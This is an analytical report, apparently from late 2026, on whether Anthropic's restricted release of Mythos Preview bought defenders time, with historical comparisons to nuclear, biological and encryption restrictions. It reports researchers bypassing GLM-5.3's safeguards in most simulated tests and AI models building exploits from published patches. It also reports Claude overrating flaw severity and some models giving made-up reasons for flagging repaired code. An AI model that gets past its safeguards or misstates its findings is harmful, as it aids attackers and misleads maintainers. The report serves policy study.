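Klarich's forecast of what attackers would do held up better than Anthropic's forecast that many other companies would have similar models in six to twelve months. One developer with a downloadable model was enough to end the restriction, and that model arrived less than six months after Anthropic's forecast.

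Z.ai also restricted access to its model, but only for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the lasting registration schemes of OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay gave Z.ai's partners time to test the model, but hardly enough to repair many of the flaws it could find, since maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

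### Had GLM-5.3 caught up?

The main evidence that other models have caught up with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, described the restricted release, called Glasswing, as a head start for defenders and wrote that comparable models "have now arrived". Their tests included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance.

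Anthropic sells a competing product and wants governments to test models like Z.ai's, so a government evaluation is a useful check on Anthropic's own. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated from its cyber tests that the model was about four months behind the American frontier. Four months before late August is late April, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

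Other tests suggest that the window stayed open longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, estimates a lag that would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of about February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

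The restricted models had also improved by August, as Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5, in June. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding and confirming flaws, scoring 84.5 per cent against 83.8. It was much worse at building attacks, completing 130 tasks in six hours while Mythos 5 completed 247. Late August is therefore a reasonable end date for the April model's lead in building attacks on a browser, but it is too early an end date for the lead in everything else that the best closed models could do by then.

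Z.ai's safeguards did little to extend the window. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, depending on the method, and other developers published altered versions of the model within days of its release. The model was also cheap to use. In one Anthropic experiment, a researcher gave a smaller version public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working attack. This cost $20.40 and took eight hours of the model's work and 20 minutes of the researcher's attention.

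### From a finding to a repair

Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to search their own software, and by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Separately, Anthropic used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. The detailed figures on repairs cover only the open-source projects.

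By May, Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) tracks the numbers into September, using Anthropic's ledger of what it has reported. Garrity researches software flaws at the security company VulnCheck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers his November update.

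| Open-source software | 22 May | September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | Not given | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported, with no repair listed | 455 (serious flaws only) | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Listed as repaired | 75 (serious flaws only) | 202 | 217 |

After seven months, Anthropic's ledger listed repairs for fewer than six in every thousand possible flaws. The true number of repairs is probably higher. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs and its ledger showed 202, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. The ledger may lag because Anthropic had updated it in bulk only twice and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. But even 421 is under 2 per cent of September's total of possible flaws.

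Most of the gap arises before anyone reports a flaw to its maintainer. Someone first has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. On 8 October Anthropic said that people had reviewed about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 possible flaws. The model finds flaws faster than people can check them, so the number of findings outside the ledger rose from about 23,400 to about 30,600 between September and November.

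The next delay is on the maintainers' side. Many were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In May, another explanation was that most of Anthropic's reports were still within the usual 90 days. By 20 August, that no longer applied to anything reported by the May update, although newer reports had started their own 90-day periods.

Some findings will never need a repair. By November Anthropic had withdrawn 419 of the ledger's entries and marked 1,654 as duplicates, together more than a quarter of the total. False leads and duplicates therefore explain part of the gap between findings and repairs, so the gap does not mean that 99 per cent of the dangerous flaws Mythos found are still there. But not all 37,966 findings should count as an achievement, because finding a flaw early protects no one until someone repairs it.

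Waiting has its own risks. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them, which shows that other people were finding the same flaws. Attackers can presumably find them too. They would also have reason to steal a private list of tens of thousands of possible flaws.

In the autumn, Anthropic began passing more of the checking to maintainers. It sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who had asked for everything at once, and released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Maintainers get the information sooner this way, but many were already short of time. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger but recorded only 15 repairs.

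### Firms that repaired their own code

Progress was much faster where the people who found a flaw could also change the code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's engineers didn't have to persuade overworked developers elsewhere to read their reports, and Firefox installs updates on most users' computers with little effort from them.

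*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that some of the 271 flaws were sandbox escapes, which are not enough on their own to break into a computer. A browser runs each website's code in a sealed-off process, the sandbox, and an escape helps only an attacker who has already taken control of that process through another flaw. Fixing an escape is still worthwhile, because an attack that relies on several flaws fails if any one of them is fixed.

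Other companies reported similar jumps. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. A software release from Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of fixes. Cloudflare needed more than access to the model, however. R&D World reports that simply asking it to find flaws in a large body of code covered only a tiny part of the code. Cloudflare got useful results by running about 50 narrow searches at once and having a different model try to disprove each finding.

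It is hard to say how much of this the restricted model caused. Anthropic also sells a scanning tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, and customers used the tool to repair over 2,100 flaws in their own code in its first three weeks on sale. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), and credited AI models in general. Mosk's comparison of companies with and without early access suggests that Glasswing had an effect. But Glasswing gave its partners money, attention and engineers' time as well as a better model, so the model may not account for the whole effect.

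A month of early access is probably most useful to an organisation that owns its code, has staff to repair it and can push the repair to users. Open-source maintainers often own their code but lack the staff to repair it and the means to push repairs to users, and the rest of the internet depends on their work.

### Was the model exceptional?

Restricting Mythos Preview gained time only if attackers couldn't already do the same things with other models. Several people in computer security thought attackers already could.

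The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes an experiment by AISLE, a company that sells its own AI search for flaws. AISLE took a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model, and gave the relevant code to eight other models, all of which recognised the flaw. One was a small open model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Results were mixed on a harder flaw in OpenBSD, where one open model worked out the whole attack and roughly the right repair, while another classified the code as safe.

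AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, later added a result that weakens the comparison. When he showed the models the repaired FreeBSD code, most still flagged it as dangerous. Three did so in every run and gave made-up reasons. A model that flags both versions has not recognised the flaw. The experiment also skipped the hardest part, because someone had already picked out the right function. In a program with 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, a model that flags every function will find the flaw along with 9,999 false alarms.

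Fort answers that software around the model can do the sorting, and that a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere will find more than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. This is a fair point about finding flaws, and Cloudflare's experience supports it. It applies less to building attacks, where AISLE accepted that Mythos might still be ahead.

Mythos Preview was tested more directly on curl, a tool that a huge number of programs use to transfer data. It examined curl's 178,000 lines of code and reported five security flaws. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a security flaw of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, called the release "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34 of them. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six that were,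 all of low severity.

Mythos had less to find in curl than in typical software, because curl's maintainers are careful and other AI tools had already searched it and reported more flaws than Mythos did. The result shows that Mythos did not make well-maintained code easy to break, but it is a poor guide to how the model would perform on the old, neglected code that many organisations run.

Claude also tended to overrate the severity of flaws. Of the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The earlier checks by security firms had shown a similar pattern. The figure of 10,000 serious flaws from Glasswing's partners may be inflated in the same way, depending on how each partner rated its findings.

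The security writer Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the data. The second complaint undercuts the first, because without the data outsiders can't show whether Mythos was better.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Chauvin, Barry and colleagues, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between building attacks and finding flaws, two abilities that are often conflated. At building attacks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws was unclear, because spending on the search had risen at the same time. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several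 other cyber tests.

AISI's results also make Mythos look less like an exception. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It later found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend, though it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster one. However, GPT-5.5 failed on the industrial control system, where Mythos Preview had succeeded.

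Chauvin and colleagues distinguish finding flaws from turning them into complete attacks, and the evidence on both sides fits that distinction. In April, finding flaws was already becoming common, while turning them into complete attacks was still rare. A restriction could therefore delay attacks, but it couldn't make defenders the only ones finding flaws. Anthropic may have had another reason to restrict the model. The Financial Times reported, citing several unnamed people, that the company didn't yet have enough computing power to serve all its customers. If so, Anthropic gave up less by restricting the model than it appeared to, though attackers still had to wait.

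### A repair can guide an attack

Glasswing's repairs could also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) measured how well an ordinary attacker could now work backwards from a published repair. They studied the *patch gap*, the time between when a repair is published in a program's source code and when it reaches users' computers.

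The Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to work and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built a successful attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Someone using one of those versions only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version.

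Preparing the experiment cost over $100,000, so a newcomer couldn't have repeated it for $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second flaw that Mozilla hadn't known about. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers spent about as much attacking Google Chrome and never broke in, though they warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

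Anthropic had already shown that its restricted model could do this kind of work. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The two studies measured success differently, so their success rates aren't comparable. But an ability that Anthropic had limited to selected defenders in the spring was available in some form to anyone by the autumn.

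This complicates the case for using an access window to find as many flaws as possible, because the benefit depends on how quickly users get the repairs. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, since their attacks took less than two days. They advise developers to keep each repair private until it is ready to ship. Fast automatic updates also protect a program for longer than any single repair does.

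### October 2026

About seven weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, several serious flaws became public within a few days. People in the security industry called the month "Black October". The security company Hacktron later checked what attackers had done with each flaw.

| Flaw | Repaired or blocked | Attacks known by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, the language behind most websites | 21 October | Widespread attempts; attackers took over 24 firewalls |
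| Brotli, a tool for compressing data | 21 October | US government lists it as exploited; few public details |
| Plex, software for home media servers | Early August | Confirmed; attackers installed software to mine cryptocurrency |
| GitLab, a service for storing code | 21 October | None reported for this flaw; attempts on an earlier one |
| Signing keys of the certificate company eMudhra | 17 October | None confirmed |

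The PHP flaws come closest to what people had feared in April. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made one work. Two groups of defenders then succeeded with AI, one using OpenAI's models and the other Google's, according to the computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan. Details leaked before the repair was ready, and volunteers did much of the work in a hurry. The head of Cloudflare said attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions.

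Far fewer succeeded, because an attack on PHP has to fit the particular version, its extensions and the application running on it. An attack that works on one target usually fails on the next. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the official disclosure. The 24 firewalls were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and two belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. Investigators saw signs that the attackers had used AI tools, but found no direct evidence that AI had written the attack itself.

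Hacktron tested how quickly AI could adapt the PHP attack to a new target. The best closed models did it within hours, while the open models it tested failed. This is some of the best evidence that limiting access to the strongest models was still useful in late October, two months after the window for the April capability had closed. Hacktron expects the gap between closed and open models to narrow.

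Some of Black October had little to do with AI. At eMudhra, the secret number behind one of the keys was 4, and the others were almost as small. Anybody could have worked them out from public certificates since April 2025. Chrome blocked the keys within two hours of the report. The same was true of the Plex attacks, which had little to do with AI either. The company had repaired its flaws in early August, while Mythos-class hacking was still in few hands, but many owners of home servers never installed the update. In October somebody published a description of the flaws, and attacks began a day later. The window had given these owners more than two months to update, but they hadn't known they needed to.

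Organisations were only somewhat quicker to fix PHP. The number of exposed machines fell by about 67 per cent in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine. PHP can also run inside products such as firewalls, and buyers may not know it is there. Dutch officials were tracking 757 products that might contain the flaw and had confirmed repairs for 144.

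Discoveries in October also showed that much remained to be found after half a year of searching. In a run that cost about $1.2 million, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. Hackaday reports that the model found 2,300 possible flaws, reproduced 1,700 and built 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Attackers would first need some other way onto the machine. A separate Linux flaw, which Anthropic reported, could be exploited without prior access and potentially exposed about 2.1 million servers, but by early November nobody had seen attackers exploit it on a large scale.

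Linux still had so many flaws that, by Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, more effort on both sides would probably have helped the attacker. Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote on 22 October that things would get much worse before they got better, and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months. If he is right, a window of under five months was much too short to finish the work.

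### Would an open release have been fine?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, went furthest in arguing that the restriction had mattered little. In early autumn he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden leap in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, a model with roughly the same abilities as Mythos, had been free to download for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

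He was answering strong warnings. In April, Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. Wiblin later put the odds that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October, after the PHP attacks, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and noted that he is not a security expert. He admitted that he should have said what he meant by "fine", and was no longer sure it was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability without predicting collapse. He thought the chaos had so far mostly affected the companies that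 run large digital services.

His best point is that a working attack is only one step towards harm. The Firefox attack works only if a victim visits the attacker's page, and the attacker then has to find a way to profit from the files. Figures on actual attacks support him. By October 2026, Microsoft had fixed over 4,000 flaws that year, but the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to use. Garrity also found that attackers were exploiting almost none of the flaws credited to Glasswing.

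September is weaker evidence of what would have happened in April without the restriction. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Mozilla, Microsoft, Cloudflare and others had spent nearly five months repairing their most widely used products, so one would expect a quiet September whether the restriction had worked or had been unnecessary. Criminals also need time to build a new tool into their operations, so a month was too short to settle much.

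The repair figures give some help in choosing between these explanations. The restriction can explain the calm only where people repaired the software. This explanation is plausible for browsers and the big commercial products, but much less so for open-source software, where the ledger lists a couple of hundred repairs among tens of thousands of possible flaws. Attackers with GLM-5.3 had nearly as much unrepaired open-source code to search in September as attackers with Mythos would have had in April, and they caused no disaster. Lambert's inference is therefore fairly strong for open-source software.

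The answer also depends on what would have happened without the restriction. Lambert compares the restricted release with an open one, which Anthropic is not known to have considered. A more likely alternative was an ordinary commercial release with filters, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Compared with that, the restriction prevented only the attacks that people would have built by getting past the filters between April and June, when Anthropic released a filtered model anyway. That benefit may not be small, since Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model.

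Nobody can observe the restriction's full effect on other people's behaviour either. The announcement prompted many organisations outside Glasswing to scan their code with public models. It may also have encouraged competitors, since Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access. Without Glasswing, defenders might have started later, and Z.ai might have put less effort into its model's hacking skills. The first effect would count in favour of the restriction and the second against it, but nobody knows how large either was.

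Researchers could still measure part of what the restricted release achieved. They could run GLM-5.3 on the April versions of software from Glasswing's partners, count the working attacks it builds, and repeat the test on the versions from late August. The drop would show how many attacks the repairs had taken away from anyone who downloaded the model. Running the same test on similar products from companies without early access would show how much of the drop would have happened anyway. Neither test could show how many criminals would have used those attacks in April, or against whom.

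## What did earlier temporary restrictions achieve?

It may take years to determine what the restricted release of Mythos Preview achieved. The outcomes of older restrictions are known, but it is still hard to tell whether a restriction caused a delay or the delay would have happened anyway. Four cases are well documented: nuclear secrecy, the 1974 halt to some genetic engineering, the pauses in research that makes viruses more dangerous, and US export controls on encryption. OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 is a smaller case, but more similar to Mythos.

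### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, whom Bostrom imagines discovering an easy way to make a nuclear bomb, tried in real life to keep the chain reaction secret. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the attempt from letters, telegrams and interviews. Szilard had the idea in 1933, patented it, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

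The danger became real in the winter of 1938–39, when chemists in Germany discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms. A chain reaction is possible only if each split releases enough new neutrons to cause at least one more. By mid-March 1939, physicists in New York and Paris had separately found that splitting uranium does release neutrons, but not exactly how many. Szilard and his friends proposed that authors send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who was first, and that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, at first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to go along with his colleagues. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

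Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, refused. He disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. He also feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. A news release had misled his team into thinking that Americans had already published the key result. On 22 April 1939 the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

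Weart thinks the plan very nearly succeeded. Even if Joliot had agreed, the plan would probably have gained little time. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that once physicists knew uranium could split, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction independently, all within about a week. Anyone who had the idea could see which measurement to make next.

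Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Without government involvement, he and other physicists held back the sensitive ones, planning to publish them later with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. One unpublished measurement showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to slow them down in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of.

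Weart suggests that publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is the best evidence that the physicists' secrecy delayed anyone, but it isn't conclusive. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon reported that impurities could explain the bad result, and the historian Mark Walker argues that army officials preferred heavy water because carbon that was pure enough looked too expensive. Germany also never made anything like the industrial effort that a bomb needed, whereas the American programme at its peak employed one in every thousand people in the country.

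In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a programme.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test, on 16 July 1945, until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. But on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published the Smyth Report, a history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Nuclear Museum says the report revealed the main secret sites and explained the basic physics. In a book review, the Federation of American Scientists quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein's argument that releasing some information can help keep the rest secret.

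The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned wartime nuclear secrecy into peacetime law. D'Agostino (2021), who interviewed Wellerstein, explains that information about nuclear weapons, their materials and nuclear energy has its own legal category, "restricted data". The government considers such information secret from the moment somebody produces it, even outside government, until officials release it. The Act also ended most cooperation with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

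By then Soviet spies had obtained much of the information the Act protected. Wartime security officers tapped phones and read mail but caught none of the spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). Klaus Fuchs and others there gave the Soviet Union a fairly complete account of how the plutonium bomb worked. According to FAS, some estimates are that this saved the Soviet Union about two years. Wellerstein thinks the saving is hard to quantify, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the information and repeated the work themselves.

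Buying up uranium probably delayed the Soviet bomb more than secrecy did, because uranium was harder for the Soviets to get than information. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin finds that the Soviet programme lost most time to a shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet heavy industry, and much less to the physics. A trust run by General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, had secretly gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Ord reports that the leader of the Soviet programme estimated that uranium found in Germany brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. But the purchases could not have worked for long, because prospectors soon found that uranium is fairly common.

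Soviet priorities mattered too. A 1995 Carnegie Corporation article, drawing on the historian David Holloway, describes how Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the American project but felt no urgency to speed up their own, even when the first American test was close. After the United States used the bomb, Stalin ordered a crash programme and promised its scientific head anything he asked for, according to a New York Review of Books review of Holloway's book.

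The Soviet crash programme took four years. The American one had taken about three and a half, and Gordin notes that no country has done it faster. So most of the American monopoly's length was the time any country needs to build a nuclear industry. Secrecy and the uranium shortage may have delayed the Soviets by little more than the time their spies saved them.

American officials had to plan without knowing how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb, and most overestimated it. In 1945 Groves gave estimates ranging from 5 to 20 years, while several physicists said five or six. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date for a Soviet test and mid-1953 the most likely. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew about the uranium shortage, but he had not allowed for what Stalin could extract from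 an exhausted country. "Five years" was a popular answer partly because people meant different things by it. Some counted from 1945 and others from the time they were speaking, so their predicted date kept getting later.

People hoped to use this time to establish international control as a lasting safeguard. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. A country that wanted a bomb would have to seize a plant or build one in secret, and either would give the others warning. In June Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations, with an added rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction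 of existing bombs first.

The two governments never agreed on the order, and by the end of 1946 the plan had effectively failed. Stalin might not have accepted any version, since every version required foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union and he had already ordered a bomb to be built. The present inspection agency was founded in 1957, when three countries had nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, when five did.

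### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The bacterium they used most, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a pioneer of the technique, was working with genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague worried that bacteria carrying such genes might infect laboratory workers. Berg could not rule this out, so he stopped the work.

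In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The deferral would last until the dangers had been better assessed or there were ways to stop such molecules from spreading. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting of scientists early the next year. They acknowledged that they were acting on potential risks, with few data, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

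Many scientists protested the halt to recombinant DNA experiments, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed to resume the research under strict rules. The general halt had lasted seven months, though some of the riskiest experiments remained off limits for longer. The National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines in July 1976.

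The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required the airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers used for the deadliest known pathogens. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 also required confirming this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

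No strain met the EK2 standard when the Asilomar meeting began. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, then built one, which the NIH certified in 1976. It needed nutrients that the gut does not supply, so it would die there if someone swallowed it.

Researchers at the NIH also tested the original fear by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli*. They found that the modified bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. As such evidence grew, the NIH relaxed the rules in steps from the end of the 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

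The letter almost certainly caused this delay. Several groups were planning the experiments, stopped when Berg's committee asked them to, and started again when the rules allowed it. Conditions were unusually good for a voluntary halt because few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on NIH money, and the researchers would have been the first to fall ill. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar, and a request to colleagues would not have stopped somebody who wanted to cause harm.

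The halt probably prevented very little harm, because the experiments turned out to be safe. Nobody could have known that in 1974, but it means the case cannot show that such a halt works against a real danger. Berg said in a 1977 interview, recounted in the history of science magazine Distillations, that the halt had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over again.

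### Viruses made more dangerous on purpose

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely infects people, but by then it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In December the US biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days.

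The attempt to restrict the papers failed within months. Vaccine researchers and health officials had a good reason to see the missing details, but no organisation had a way to decide who qualified or to send the details only to them. In March the board looked at revised versions and withdrew its objection, and both papers were out by the end of June. The pause on experiments lasted until January 2013, longer than the researchers had planned. During the pause, the US government wrote its first policy on reviewing "dual-use" biology, research that could easily help somebody do harm, and several countries reconsidered the safety conditions for work with H5N1.

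A longer pause followed in October 2014, after accidents at American government laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. The government stopped funding experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. This affected about 20 projects, some of which soon received exemptions. During the pause the government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits, took advice from the NSABB, and planned for a panel of officials to review such proposals before they were funded. It lifted the pause in December 2017. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years.

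A stricter review policy, issued in 2024, never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was due to start on 6 May 2025 and institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, and suspended federal funding for the research in question. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing it.

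The replacement came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers work with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more contagious pathogen or one that resists treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that only might produce such an outcome can be funded after an independent body confirms that it falls outside the ban. Scientists must first judge their own projects, and the body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. Officials must review the policy at least every four years.

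The policy does not ban privately funded research or purely computational work, and it keeps the laboratory licensing that followed the anthrax letters. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, told scientists that flagged projects would stay paused until the new rules and the review body were in place. By then, those projects had been waiting for nearly 15 months. The policy required agencies to set up the body by 18 October and publish their guidance by 17 November.

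These pauses delayed the projects they covered, since scientists stopped work they had planned or begun. It is much less clear that they delayed the capability. The 2012 pause came after the two teams had made their viruses, and the details became public before it ended. The funding pauses applied only to scientists with US government funding.

The pauses also produced mostly procedures. Review panels can catch a reckless proposal, but they do not protect anyone from a virus that somebody has already made. Esvelt's respirators, monitoring and clean air would protect people, but none of the pauses had a programme to build them. The 2025 suspension did not produce a procedure for over a year, although the procedure it replaced was ready to start the next day. People who think the experiments are too dangerous to do at all may still count every month without them as a gain.

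### Strong encryption

Encryption is mainly a protective technology, but it also hides messages from intelligence agencies. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) describe how the US government used export law to limit the spread of encryption. They are not neutral, as Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography and both opposed the controls. The law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home.

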